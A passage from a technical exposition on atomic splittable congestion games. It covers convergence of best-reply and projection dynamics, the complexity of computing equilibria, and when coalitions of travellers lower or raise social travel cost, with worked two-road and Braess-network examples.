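Replying in turn avoids this because, when one coalition reroutes, the potential function $P$ changes by exactly as much as that coalition's own cost. Every reply that benefits a coalition therefore also lowers $P$. On the two roads, $P$ is strictly convex, and minimising it over one coalition's traffic at a time leads to its only minimum. The argument holds on any network if costs are affine and strictly increasing.

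Simultaneous replies also converge if each coalition moves only a small enough fraction $\theta$ of the way to its best reply. If all coalitions' traffic has the same error, each round multiplies that error by $1 - \theta(K+1)/2$, so it shrinks if $\theta$ is below $4/(K+1)$. Three coalitions that start at zero and move halfway to their best replies reach the equilibrium in one round.

For other costs, a sufficient condition is that a coalition's own traffic affects its marginal costs more than everyone else's traffic combined. On the two roads, the difference between a coalition's two marginal costs changes by 22 when a unit of its own traffic moves to road 1, and by 11 when a unit of another coalition's traffic does. The condition therefore fails once there are two other coalitions. Without a potential function, replying in turn is not guaranteed to converge either. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness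 and Frank–Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* credits Mertzios with convergence results for two coalitions on series-parallel networks.

### Small steps against the marginal cost

Instead of computing best replies, one can shift a little traffic away from routes with high marginal cost and look again. Write $F(x)$ for the list of marginal costs to all coalitions on all roads. The projection method repeats the step

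$$x \;\leftarrow\; \Pi\bigl(x - \tau F(x)\bigr),$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive number and $\Pi$ replaces its argument by the nearest feasible flow. With $\tau = 1$ this is the map in the existence proof that used Brouwer's theorem, and the flows it leaves unchanged are the solutions of the variational inequality.

The method converges if $F$ is strongly monotone and $\tau$ is small enough. Strong monotonicity means that for some $\mu > 0$

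$$\bigl\langle F(x) - F(y),\, x - y\bigr\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\,\|x-y\|^2$$

for all feasible $x$ and $y$, where the angle brackets denote the sum of products over all coalitions and roads. Suppose also that $F$ never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the flow. Projection onto a convex set cannot increase the distance between two points, so each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most

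$$1 - 2\tau\mu + \tau^2 L^2.$$

This is less than 1 if $\tau < 2\mu/L^2$. On the two roads, as long as every coalition keeps using both, a projection step moves each coalition a fraction $11\tau$ of the way to its best reply. With three coalitions, $\tau$ must therefore be below 1/11 to avoid the endless swing.

Strong monotonicity fails for the Bureau of Public Roads formula with its usual exponent of 4, because the slope of the cost is zero on an empty road, and no $\mu > 0$ will do if some roads may be empty. The weaker property of monotonicity, which is the same inequality with $\mu = 0$, still holds for up to five coalitions. This follows from a condition in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank–Wolfe Dynamics*, by which $F$ is monotone on every network with $K$ coalitions exactly when all costs satisfy

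$$x\,c_a''(x) \;\le\; \frac{2(K+1)}{K-1}\,c_a'(x).$$

Under monotonicity alone, the projection method can spiral outwards. The simplest illustration has two unconstrained variables with $F(u,v) = (v, -u)$, whose only solution is at the origin. The step from any point is at right angles to the line towards the origin, and it increases the distance by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. The extragradient method corrects this by looking ahead. It takes a trial step, evaluates the marginal costs there, and then uses those costs to step from the original point:

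$$\bar x = \Pi\bigl(x - \tau F(x)\bigr), \qquad x \;\leftarrow\; \Pi\bigl(x - \tau F(\bar x)\bigr).$$

In the illustration, the extragradient method multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1 - \tau^2 + \tau^4}$ in each step. With $\tau = 1/2$, each step of the plain method moves 12 per cent further away, while each step of the extragradient method comes 10 per cent closer. In general, the extragradient method converges if $F$ is monotone and $\tau < 1/L$. Each step requires two evaluations of the marginal costs. In *Equilibrium programming using proximal-like algorithms*, Flåm and Antipin apply the same idea of predicting and then correcting to a wider class of games. Their prediction and correction each solve a convex minimisation problem with a penalty for moving far from the current point.

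These methods also work for the network oligopoly of *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria*, in which firms choose quantities as well as routes. The list $F$ then includes the negative of each firm's marginal revenue, so a step raises the quantity shipped when the last unit earns more than it costs to transport. Convergence requires the enlarged list to be monotone. Marcotte's *Algorithms for the Network Oligopoly Problem* proposed several iterative methods for such games. According to Bhaskar and Lolakapuri (2018), in *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions*, his convergence results rest on sufficient conditions, so they do not establish whether the methods converge when those conditions fail.

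### Coalitions that adjust on their own

The projection method can run without a central computer, because each coalition can compute its part of the step from its own traffic, each road's cost and the slope of that cost. A coalition need not know who else is travelling. *Network games; adaptations to Nash-Cournot equilibrium* (Flåm and Horvath, 1996) develops a decentralised method of this sort for players who share a network. It is a subgradient method, so it also handles costs with kinks, where the slope is undefined and a player may use any value between the slopes on either side.

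The method also tolerates random errors in the data, which matters to a dispatcher who can only estimate delays from yesterday's journeys. Methods of this type usually take steps that shrink towards zero but whose sum grows without limit, such as $1/t$ on day $t$. Errors in individual measurements then tend to average out, and the coalition can still change its route choices as much as it needs to reach the equilibrium. However, late steps are tiny, so convergence can be slow even when the data are exact.

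An even simpler rule requires only a shortest-route calculation. In Frank–Wolfe dynamics, each coalition continuously shifts traffic towards the route that currently has the lowest marginal cost to it. Unlike a best reply, this rule ignores how that marginal cost rises as the traffic arrives. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank–Wolfe Dynamics* proves that traffic nonetheless converges to the set of equilibria from every starting point if costs satisfy the curvature condition above. Traffic on the two roads converges in this way for any number of coalitions. The cycles in the table are consistent with this result because those coalitions moved all their traffic at once, whereas Frank–Wolfe dynamics describe gradual change.

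The paper also studies a version with a small quadratic penalty that keeps the target from jumping between routes. Its resting point can differ slightly from the Nash equilibrium. For this version the curvature condition is necessary as well as sufficient, in the following sense. Suppose a family of cost functions is closed under rescaling and adding constants, and some member violates the condition. Then one can build a network with costs from the family on which a resting point is unstable. One such example has three coalitions and polynomial costs of degree six. With three coalitions, a polynomial with nonnegative coefficients must have degree at least six to violate the condition.

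In a network of parallel roads, a resting point at which every coalition uses every road is locally stable even if the condition fails, so traffic that starts close enough will return to it.

### Convex costs on parallel roads

A method that converges may still take impractically long, so complexity theorists ask whether the running time can be polynomial in the size of the input and the number of correct digits required. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri gave the first such algorithms for coalitions of different sizes and convex costs that are not affine, but only for parallel roads and only if there are few coalitions or few roads.

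Their starting point is to look for marginal costs instead of flows. Suppose one guesses, for every coalition, the marginal cost $M^k$ that it has on all the roads it uses. On a road used by $n$ of them, adding up the equations $c(x) + x^k c'(x) = M^k$ gives

$$n\,c(x) + x\,c'(x) = \sum_k M^k.$$

The left side increases with $x$, so a binary search finds the total traffic, and each coalition's share is $(M^k - c(x))/c'(x)$. To decide which coalitions use the road, the algorithm adds them in order of decreasing $M^k$ until the next coalition's guess is no higher than the road's cost. A coalition's traffic, summed over all roads, is the number of members it would need for the guess to be correct.

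In the running example, with two coalitions of size 1/2 on the two roads, the correct marginal cost for both is 116/11, about 10.55. Guessing 10.5 for both implies a size of 0.483 each, which is too small. Raising the first guess to 11 while leaving the second at 10.5 gives sizes of 0.85 and 0.30. In general, raising one coalition's marginal cost increases its own implied size and reduces the others', which makes a nested search possible. For each trial value of $M^1$, the algorithm searches for the value of $M^2$ that gives the second coalition its true size, then checks whether the first coalition's implied size is too large or too small. Each further coalition adds another layer of search, so the running time grows exponentially with the number of coalitions.

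The other algorithm's running time is exponential in the number of roads instead. Coalitions that use the same set of roads can exchange members without changing the road totals, as the coalitions of 0.6 and 0.4 showed, so the algorithm treats them as equal in size and needs only one guess for the whole group. The groups are not known in advance, so the algorithm has to try the possible groupings. On parallel roads, a larger coalition uses every road that a smaller one uses, so each group contains coalitions that are consecutive in order of size. With $n$ coalitions and $m$ roads, this leaves about $n^m$ groupings to try.

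Having found the road totals, the algorithm still has to divide them among the coalitions. This is easy on any network, as Bhaskar and Lolakapuri note, crediting a paper by Swamy. If $h_a$ is the total traffic on road $a$ at equilibrium, the cost $c_a(h_a)$ and the slope $c_a'(h_a)$ are known numbers, and coalition $k$'s traffic minimises

$$\sum_a \Bigl[c_a(h_a)\,x_a^k + \tfrac12\,c_a'(h_a)\,(x_a^k)^2\Bigr]$$

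over its feasible flows. The difficult part is finding the totals.

Much remains unsettled for general networks with nonlinear costs. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which no coalition's cost exceeds a given amount. Their proof builds on the networks with several equilibria described in the previous section, and translates the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given target, into this decision problem. Finding an equilibrium with no limit on the coalitions' costs might be easier.

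### When coalitions face different costs

Two coalitions may have different costs on the same road, for example because one runs heavy lorries and the other vans. The potential function for affine costs then no longer applies. Klimm and Warode (2018), in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, prove that computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when costs $a_{a,k}\,x + b_{a,k}$ depend on the coalition as well as the road. This holds even for two coalitions on a network without crossing roads.

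PPAD is a class of search problems that can be solved by following a path from a known starting state to its end. Each state has at most one predecessor and one successor. Each step can be computed quickly, but the path may be exponentially long. A problem is complete for PPAD if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with finitely many options for each player is one of the problems in PPAD.

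Klimm and Warode trace a path of equilibria as demand changes. They multiply every coalition's traffic by $\lambda$, starting from $\lambda = 0$, where the roads are empty. As long as each coalition keeps to the same roads, the equilibrium conditions are linear and the flow moves along a straight line. When a coalition starts or stops using a road, the path bends, and the algorithm solves the new equations. With coalition-specific costs, it may have to lower $\lambda$ for a while before it can continue towards $\lambda = 1$. The same analysis shows that, apart from exceptional demands and constants, these games have an odd number of equilibria, while one of the exceptional games has infinitely many.

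If all coalitions have the same affine costs, $\lambda$ never has to fall. The algorithm then lists the equilibria for all levels of demand in time polynomial in the length of the list, except in certain degenerate cases. A planner can use the list when she expects traffic to grow but does not know by how much. In the two-road example, where the coalitions have 60 and 40 per cent of the total traffic $\lambda$, the list has only three entries.

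| Total traffic $\lambda$ | Larger coalition on road 1 | Smaller coalition on road 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 9/16 to 3/4 | $(16\lambda - 9)/22$ | 0 |
| 3/4 to 1 | $(6\lambda - 3)/11$ | $(4\lambda - 3)/11$ |

The problem is hard even without coalitions. Klimm and Warode show that it is also PPAD-complete for individuals who belong to classes with different affine costs, which settled a question posed by Meunier and Pradeau.

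For parallel roads, Harks and Timmermans found a polynomial-time algorithm that allows such differences, provided the coalition-specific costs are affine. It first restricts coalitions to moving traffic in large packets and finds an equilibrium. It then repeatedly halves the packet size and moves packets until it reaches equilibrium again. Suppose, for example, that two coalitions of size 1/2 use the two roads. With packets of 1/2, one coalition takes road 1 and the other road 2. With packets of 1/4, each sends 1/4 by road 1. With packets of 1/8, one sends 1/4 by road 1 and the other 1/8, and with packets of 1/16 both send 3/16, or 0.188, compared with the exact value of 0.182. Starting with very small packets could require exponentially many moves. Halving keeps the number of moves at each stage moderate because equilibria at successive packet sizes are close together.

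*Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks 2026) extends this method to coalitions that face a limit on how much they may send along each set of roads. Adding a road to a larger set raises the limit by no more than adding it to a smaller set within it. The flows that satisfy these limits form a polymatroid. An example is a haulier with a limited number of permits for parallel roads.

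With such limits, a packet sometimes cannot move from one road to another unless other packets move too. Harks shows that equilibria at packet sizes $k$ and $h$ are still close. With $n$ coalitions and $m$ roads, the traffic on any road differs between them by at most a constant times $nm^2(k+h)$, whatever the coefficients of the costs. Once the packets are small enough, the algorithm can identify the exact equilibrium, because the equilibrium flows are fractions whose denominators have a known upper bound. The algorithm does not contradict the hardness result of Klimm and Warode, because route choice on a general network usually does not form a polymatroid. It also does not readily extend to other convex costs, for which equilibrium flows may be irrational.

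Equilibria are hard to compute when players are indivisible, even if their costs are the same and proportional to traffic. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) considers players who each choose one route, possibly at random, on a network where a road with $k$ users costs a fixed multiple of $k$. Finding an equilibrium is complete for CLS, a class of problems solvable both by following a path and by repeatedly improving a potential function, though either may take exponentially many steps. If coalitions can divide their traffic, the same road costs give a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly. Rosenthal's potential function helps less with indivisible players because they can change it only in jumps, and it may take a long series of small improvements before nobody can gain by switching.

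## Networks in which coalitions reduce travel cost

Every equilibrium so far on the two roads has had an average cost at or below the Wardrop value of 10.09. A planner could check whether coalitions also help in her own city by computing the equilibria in each case, but for traffic between two points this is often unnecessary. Theorems show that on many such networks, no set of coalitions can raise the social cost above its Wardrop value.

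### The price of collusion

Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler introduced the price of collusion in 2006 to measure this effect. It is the social cost of the worst equilibrium with coalitions, divided by the social cost of the Wardrop equilibrium for the same traffic without them. When half the travellers on the two roads form a coalition, the price of collusion is $8.82/10.09$, or about 0.87. If a class of networks has a price of collusion of 1, coalitions never raise the social cost on any network in the class. The price of collusion for a class is not below 1, because a small enough coalition may change nothing.

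The price of anarchy compares an equilibrium with the social optimum instead. If $x$ is an equilibrium with coalitions, $w$ the Wardrop equilibrium and $y$ the optimum, then

$$\frac{C(x)}{C(y)} = \frac{C(x)}{C(w)}\cdot\frac{C(w)}{C(y)}.$$

Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang (2010) point out in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* that a bound on the price of collusion converts any bound on the price of anarchy for individual travellers into one for coalitions. Where the price of collusion is 1, the bound of 4/3 for individuals with affine costs also holds for coalitions.

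### Parallel roads

Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler proved that coalitions never raise the social cost on parallel roads if road costs are differentiable and convex and never fall as traffic grows. Wan also assumed that costs strictly increase with traffic, and proved that each coalition's average cost and each individual's cost are then lower than at the Wardrop equilibrium, unless the traffic on every road stays at its Wardrop level.

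Her proof compares the traffic $x_r$ on each road with its Wardrop traffic $w_r$. A road is overloaded if it has more traffic than in the Wardrop equilibrium and underloaded if it has less. Let $W$ be everyone's travel cost in the Wardrop equilibrium. An underloaded road had some traffic in that equilibrium, so its cost was $W$ and is now below $W$. An overloaded road had a cost of at least $W$, so its cost is now above $W$. Individuals choose the roads with the lowest cost, which are underloaded, so their travel cost is less than $W$.

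Coalitions need a longer argument because some of their members travel on overloaded roads. It is enough to consider the largest coalition, since no other has a higher average cost. The largest coalition uses every overloaded road $r$, because individuals avoid these roads and a larger coalition uses every road that a smaller one uses. Its marginal cost on $r$ is therefore no higher than on any underloaded road $s$:

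$$c_r(x_r) + x_r^1 c_r'(x_r) \;\le\; c_s(x_s) + x_s^1 c_s'(x_s).$$

Since $c_r(x_r)$ is greater than $c_s(x_s)$, the delay term $x_r^1 c_r'$ must be smaller than $x_s^1 c_s'$.

Suppose the traffic now returns to the Wardrop pattern, and the other coalitions move first, from overloaded to underloaded roads, while the largest coalition keeps its routes. For each unit they move from $r$ to $s$, the largest coalition's travel cost falls by $x_r^1 c_r'$ on $r$ and rises by a larger amount, $x_s^1 c_s'$, on $s$. The increase remains larger throughout the move because the cost functions are convex, so their slopes can only rise on roads that gain traffic and fall on roads that lose it.

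The largest coalition then moves its own surplus off the overloaded roads. This move would have raised its cost even at the original equilibrium, and the underloaded roads are now at least as crowded as they were then, so its cost rises. At the end every road in use costs $W$, so the coalition's average cost is $W$ and must have started lower.

With two coalitions of size 1/2 on the two roads, each initially has an average travel cost of 8.45. If one returns to its share of the Wardrop pattern, the other's average cost rises to 9.27. If the other returns too, the average cost is 10.09 for both.

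### Large coalitions gain less

Individuals always pay the least, since they use only the cheapest roads. Among coalitions, Wan proves that a smaller one pays no more on average than a larger one. Let $M^k$ be the marginal cost to coalition $k$ on the roads it uses. On each of these roads it has traffic

$$x_r^k = \frac{M^k - c_r}{c_r'},$$

and a larger coalition $l$ has $(M^l - M^k)/c_r'$ more. One can therefore think of the larger coalition's traffic as a copy of the smaller one's with an extra amount added. On the shared roads, the extra amount is in proportion to $1/c_r'$. The smaller coalition's own traffic has the further factor $M^k - c_r$, which is greatest on the cheapest roads, so on average the extra traffic cannot be cheaper. Any roads that only the larger coalition uses are more expensive still.

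On the two roads, coalitions of size 0.6 and 0.4 have average costs of 8.73 and 8.05. The larger coalition has 0.2 more traffic, and ten elevenths of this extra traffic is on road 1. The average cost of the extra traffic is 10.09, while the cost of road 2 is 7.36.

### One coalition of growing size

A coalition on the two roads must include more than a tenth of the travellers before it changes the traffic. Wan derives this threshold for any set of parallel roads. Suppose that a single coalition of size $T$ leaves every road at its Wardrop level. All roads in use then cost $W$, and the coalition's marginal costs $W + x_r^1 c_r'(w_r)$ are equal if

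$$x_r^1 = \frac{T}{A\,c_r'(w_r)}, \qquad A = \sum_{r \text{ in use}} \frac{1}{c_r'(w_r)}.$$

Individuals can make up the rest of the traffic only if $x_r^1$ is no greater than $w_r$. The coalition must also have no reason to open up an unused road, so its marginal cost elsewhere, $W + T/A$, must not exceed the cost $c_r(0)$ of that road when empty. Both conditions hold as long as $T$ is at most

$$\tilde T = A \cdot \min\Bigl\{\, \min_{r \text{ in use}} w_r\,c_r'(w_r),\; \min_{r \text{ unused}} \bigl(c_r(0) - W\bigr) \Bigr\}.$$

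The product $w_r c_r'(w_r)$ is the delay that one more unit of traffic causes to everyone on road $r$. It is 1/11 on road 1 and 100/11 on road 2. Since $A = 1 + 1/10$, the threshold is $1.1 \times 1/11 = 1/10$.

An unused road can lower the threshold considerably. Suppose a third road has cost $x + 10.1$. Individuals ignore it because, even when empty, it costs slightly more than their current 10.09. But a coalition starts to use the road once it includes more than a hundredth of the travellers, because members who take that road do not delay the coalition's other members.

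Wan proves that above the threshold, the individuals' cost, the coalition's average cost and the social cost all fall as the coalition grows. On the two roads, a coalition of size $T$ lowers each individual's cost by $(50T-5)/11$ and its members' average cost by $(10T-1)^2/(44T)$, compared with the Wardrop equilibrium.

| Coalition size $T$ | Saving per individual | Average saving per member | Average saving overall | Price of collusion |
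|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 1.36 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 2.27 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 3.18 | 1.39 | 1.75 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | – | 1.84 | 1.84 | 0.82 |

Just above the threshold, almost all the benefit goes to outsiders. Their saving rises steadily once the coalition's share of travellers passes 1/10, while the members' saving grows with the square of the excess over 1/10. A coalition with a fifth of the travellers saves each outsider four times as much as it saves its average member.

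To see why members gain from growth, suppose that a coalition expands from size $S$ to size $T$ by recruiting individuals. On every road, the flow of remaining individuals is no greater than the total flow before the expansion, so the coordinator could restore the old totals by assigning members to make up the difference. The coalition's total cost would then equal the old members' previous costs plus the recruits' previous costs as individuals. Since individuals have no higher travel costs than members, the coalition's average cost would be no higher than it was at size $S$. The coordinator can make the average strictly lower still by choosing the coalition's best reply.

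The social cost needs a separate argument, because members have higher travel costs than individuals and there are now more members. Roads that gain traffic as the coalition grows carry only members, so the coalition counts all the delay that an extra vehicle causes there. Roads that lose traffic may also carry individuals, whose delay the coalition ignores. Since the coalition's marginal cost is the same on both sets of roads, the full marginal cost to society is at least as high on the roads that lost traffic as on those that gained it. Moving the traffic back would therefore raise the social cost.

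Wan can extend only the result about individuals to the case of several coalitions. If some members leave any coalition to travel on their own, the individuals' cost stays the same or rises. When another coalition is present, a coalition's average cost may rise or fall as it grows.

### Equal coalitions on any network

Cominetti and colleagues prove that if all coalitions have the same size and the same endpoints, dividing the same traffic among fewer, larger coalitions never raises the social cost, whatever the layout of the roads. They assume increasing, convex costs.

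The proof uses the programme of the previous section, in which the total traffic of $K$ equal coalitions minimises $C(x) + (K-1)B(x)$, where $C$ is the social cost and $B$ is Beckmann's sum of integrals. Let $x$ be the equilibrium with $K$ coalitions and $y$ the equilibrium with a smaller number $J$. Each flow minimises its own programme, so

$$C(x) + (K-1)B(x) \le C(y) + (K-1)B(y),$$
$$C(y) + (J-1)B(y) \le C(x) + (J-1)B(x).$$

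Adding these inequalities gives $(K-J)\bigl(B(x)-B(y)\bigr) \le 0$, so $B(x) \le B(y)$. The inequality for $y$ then gives $C(y) \le C(x)$.

The comparison with individuals is just as short. The Wardrop equilibrium $w$ minimises $B$, so

$$C(x) + (K-1)B(x) \;\le\; C(w) + (K-1)B(w) \;\le\; C(w) + (K-1)B(x),$$

and therefore $C(x) \le C(w)$. Equal coalitions all have the same average cost, so each of them shares in the saving.

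The theorem applies even to networks where individuals do badly. In an example from Bhaskar and colleagues, one unit of traffic travels from $O$ to $D$ through the junctions $P$ and $Q$. Roads $OP$ and $QD$ cost $7x$, roads $PD$ and $OQ$ cost $2x+6$, and a link from $P$ to $Q$ costs $x+2$. Without the link, individuals would divide evenly between the two routes, and each would have a travel cost of 10.5. With the link, 3/11 of them use it and everyone's travel cost rises to 11.18. This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everybody's journey longer.

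A single coalition of all travellers leaves the link empty and keeps the average cost at 10.5. Two equal coalitions send 3 per cent of the traffic over the link, and the average cost is 10.54. Ten equal coalitions send 21 per cent over it, and the average cost is 10.94, still below the Wardrop value.

The theorem also covers coalitions of different sizes if they all use the same roads at equilibrium. Each road then carries the same total traffic as it would with coalitions of equal size, so the social cost is also the same.

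### Redistributing traffic on series-parallel networks

The network in the last example is not series-parallel, because its link means it cannot be built by joining pieces end to end or side by side. For traffic with one origin and one destination, Bhaskar and colleagues prove that series-parallel networks have a price of collusion of 1, whatever the sizes of the coalitions. Their proof requires road costs that are differentiable and convex and never fall as traffic grows.

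The argument begins with affine costs and compares the actual coalitions with equal ones. For example, three coalitions might have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the traffic. If each had 1/3 instead, the social cost could not exceed its value at the Wardrop equilibrium. To get from the equal sizes to the actual ones, the third coalition first shrinks to 0.2 while the other two each grow to 0.4. Then 0.1 of the traffic moves from the second coalition to the first. If no transfer raises the social cost, the social cost with the actual coalitions is also no higher than at the Wardrop equilibrium.

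On the two roads, the average cost stays at 8.71 until the last coalition has shrunk to 0.225 and stops using road 1. As the coalition shrinks further, the average cost falls to 8.68, and it stays there during the final transfer. The social cost falls only while the shrinking coalition uses fewer roads than the growing ones.

The general proof depends on the nesting property, which holds on series-parallel networks as well as on parallel roads. Under this property, a larger coalition has more traffic than a smaller one on every road that either of them uses. So when a coalition shrinks, the coalitions that grow are already using its routes.

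When costs are affine, nesting implies what Bhaskar and colleagues call the Frozen Lemma. If one coalition changes size, any other coalition that uses only roads the first one uses keeps the same traffic on each road. On the two roads, a growing coalition that uses both sends ten elevenths of its new traffic by road 1 and one eleventh by road 2. The cost of road 2 rises ten times as fast with traffic, so the cost of both roads rises by the same amount and nobody else has a reason to switch.

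For two coalitions, this leads to a simple formula. Let $R_k$ be the rise in the cost of each route coalition $k$ uses when it adds one unit of traffic and divides it so that all these routes rise equally. If $v_2$ is the size of the smaller coalition, then moving traffic from it to the larger one lowers the social cost at the rate

$$\tfrac12\, v_2\,(R_2 - R_1)$$

per unit moved. This is never negative, because a coalition with more routes can spread its extra traffic more thinly. On the two roads, $R_1 = 10/11$ for a coalition that uses both roads and $R_2 = 10$ for one that uses only road 2. If the smaller coalition has 0.2 of the traffic, the rate is 0.91. With more than two coalitions there are further terms, but Bhaskar and colleagues show that the social cost still cannot rise.

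Without nesting, a transfer can raise the social cost. In the network with the link from $P$ to $Q$, two coalitions of 1/2 have a social cost of 10.54, while coalitions of 0.8 and 0.2 have a social cost of 10.64. The smaller coalition sends nearly half its traffic over the link, which the larger one avoids. The proof therefore fails for this network, although the social cost is still well below the 11.18 that results when all travellers choose routes individually.

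### From affine to convex costs

Now suppose that costs are convex, and let $g$ be an equilibrium with coalitions. We replace each road's cost function by its tangent at the traffic $g_a$. The cost and slope at that traffic do not change, so every coalition has the same marginal costs. Therefore $g$ is still an equilibrium, with the same social cost.

The Wardrop equilibrium generally does change. A convex function is never below its tangents, so the replacement never raises road costs. On a series-parallel network, a theorem of Milchtaich's implies that individuals' equilibrium travel cost then doesn't rise either. The replacement therefore leaves the numerator of the price of collusion unchanged and cannot increase the denominator. Since the ratio is at most 1 with affine costs, it is also at most 1 with the original costs. The argument can fail on other networks because of Braess's paradox,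 in which lower road costs may make individuals worse off.

For example, suppose that one road always costs 1 and a parallel road costs $x^2$, where $x$ is the fraction of traffic on it. Individuals all take the second road, and each has a cost of 1. Two equal coalitions put 0.707 of the traffic on it, and their average cost is 0.646. If the second road's cost is replaced by its tangent at 0.707, which is $1.414x - 0.5$, individuals all still take that road, but their cost is only 0.914. The coalitions' average cost doesn't change, so the price of collusion is 0.646 with the original cost and 0.707 with the tangent.

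The theorem holds even when there are several equilibria, because one can take tangents at any of them. Three or more coalition sizes can produce multiple equilibria on a series-parallel network, as the five-road example showed. The theorem also extends to composite equilibria if every road's cost has a positive slope. With the tangents as costs, the composite equilibrium is unique, and replacing the individuals with ever smaller coalitions gives equilibria that approach it. The social cost of each of these equilibria is at most the Wardrop value, so the same is true of the composite equilibrium.

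### A bound that depends on the number of coalitions

When costs are steep, individuals may do so badly that a guarantee that coalitions do as well as them is weak. Bhaskar and colleagues also guarantee that, in series-parallel networks, $K$ coalitions with common endpoints have a social cost of at most $K$ times the optimum, however steep the costs.

The proof considers one coalition at a time. Without that coalition's traffic, the network carries less traffic than at the social optimum. On a series-parallel network, the coalition can then choose routes so that the total traffic on each road it uses is at most the optimal amount. Its travel cost on these routes would be at most the optimal social cost, which is the combined cost of all travellers at the optimum. The coalition's best reply costs no more than this, so the total cost of the $K$ coalitions is at most $K$ times the optimal social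 cost.

If the second road in the last example has travel cost $x^{10}$ instead, the average travel cost is still 1 when everyone chooses individually, while the optimum is 0.28. With two coalitions, the average is guaranteed to be at most 0.57. If the two are equal in size, it is 0.30, so even two coalitions can remove almost all the inefficiency.

### Other networks between two points

*Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* (Huang, 2013) extends the positive result to well-designed networks, which are the networks from the previous section on which the optimal traffic on each road never falls as total traffic grows. They include all series-parallel networks. With affine costs, coalitions never raise the social cost on these networks. Huang notes that the redistribution argument of Bhaskar and colleagues already applies to them because they also have the nesting property.

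The network with the link is not well designed. When total traffic is below 1/4, all of it takes the link at the optimum, which avoids the fixed cost of 6 on roads $PD$ and $OQ$. As total traffic rises above 1/4, the optimal traffic on the link falls. It is zero once the total reaches 0.8, because $OP$ and $QD$ are then too congested for anyone to use both.

Huang also compares the equilibrium before and after existing coalitions merge, which is a stricter test than a comparison with individuals. A merger never raises the social cost when costs are affine and the network is well-designed. The proof increases traffic from zero in both equilibria and compares how fast their social costs rise. If costs are not affine or the network is not well-designed, a merger can raise the social cost. On a series-parallel network with convex costs, a merger might therefore undo part of the saving from the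 separate coalitions, but the social cost would still not exceed its Wardrop value.

Coalitions make no difference on networks between two points where every road costs $r_a x^b$, with the same exponent $b$ but possibly different multiples $r_a$. Altman and colleagues proved that the Wardrop equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium and the social optimum then coincide. To see why, suppose that a coalition with a share $\theta$ of all traffic takes the share $\theta$ of the Wardrop traffic on every road. Its marginal cost on each road is $(1 + \theta b)$ times the ordinary cost, so routes with equal costs also have equal marginal costs. For example, if the two roads cost $x$ and $10x$, 10/11 of the traffic takes road 1 and everyone's travel cost is 0.91, with or without coalitions. In the running example, the constants of 10 and 1 allow a coalition to improve on the individuals' choices.

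## How coalitions can raise travel cost, and by how much

Coalitions never raise the social cost on parallel roads, but they can on some other networks, even though fewer people are then working against each other. In *Traffic Equilibrium Paradoxes*, Catoni and Pallottino (1991) gave numerical examples in which the total cost rises as the number of independent players falls. They were concerned that a route guidance service that reroutes many vehicles to relieve congestion could make it worse. Building on their work, Cominetti and colleagues found examples in which a coalition raises even its own members' cost. These examples also refuted a claim, made independently in two 2005 papers, that the price of anarchy is never higher with coalitions than with individuals.

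### A coalition that makes room for others

Two groups, each with a traffic of 1, travel between different pairs of points. Both can use a shared road with cost $x$. Each group also has a private road, which always costs 1.9 for the first group and 2.8 for the second.

If everyone chooses individually, the whole second group takes the shared road, and 0.9 of the first group joins it there. The travel cost is then 1.9 on both the shared road and the first group's private road, so everyone has a travel cost of 1.9 and the social cost is 3.80.

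If the second group forms a coalition with all its members on the shared road, its marginal cost there is $1.9 + 1 = 2.9$, compared with 2.8 on its private road. Its best reply is to move 0.05 of its traffic to the private road, which would lower its total cost from 1.9 to 1.8975 if nobody else moved. But the shared road now costs only 1.85, so individuals switch to it from their private road until it costs 1.9 again. The coalition then benefits from moving a little more traffic, and individuals replace that too. The process ends with 0.9 of the coalition and all the individuals on the shared road, where the coalition's marginal cost is $1.9 + 0.9 = 2.8$.

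| | Everyone chooses individually | Second group forms a coalition | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's traffic on the shared road | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Second group's traffic on the shared road | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cost of the shared road | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| First group's total cost | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Second group's total cost | 1.90 | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| Social cost | 3.80 | 3.89 | 2.90 |

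The shared road ends up as busy as before. The only lasting change is that 0.1 of the coalition now travels on its private road at a cost of 2.8, while 0.1 of the individuals have left a road where the cost was 1.9. This raises the social cost by $0.1 \times (2.8 - 1.9) = 0.09$, all of which falls on the coalition.

The coalition would be better off in the Wardrop pattern, but that pattern is not a Nash equilibrium. As long as the individuals' routes are fixed, the coalition can always gain by withdrawing some traffic. (If it could commit to its routes before the individuals chose theirs, it could avoid the loss.)

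In the running example, where the two roads have travel costs $x+10$ and $10x+1$, individuals also offset a small coalition's moves, but nobody's travel cost rises because both groups can use the same two roads. In the present example, the individuals who offset the coalition's move leave a road with a lower travel cost than the one the coalition moves to.

The effect is larger if the two private roads cost 1.41 and 1.83. The coalition then leaves only 0.41 of its traffic on the shared road. The social cost rises by 8.6 per cent and the coalition's own cost by 17 per cent.

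A steeper shared road makes it larger still. Suppose the shared road costs $x^d$, and choose the private costs so that at equilibrium the coalition keeps $s$ on the shared road and the individuals are just willing to stay there. The first group's private road then costs $p = (1+s)^d$, and the coalition's costs $p + s\,d\,(1+s)^{d-1}$. Without the coalition everyone would pay $p$, so the price of collusion is

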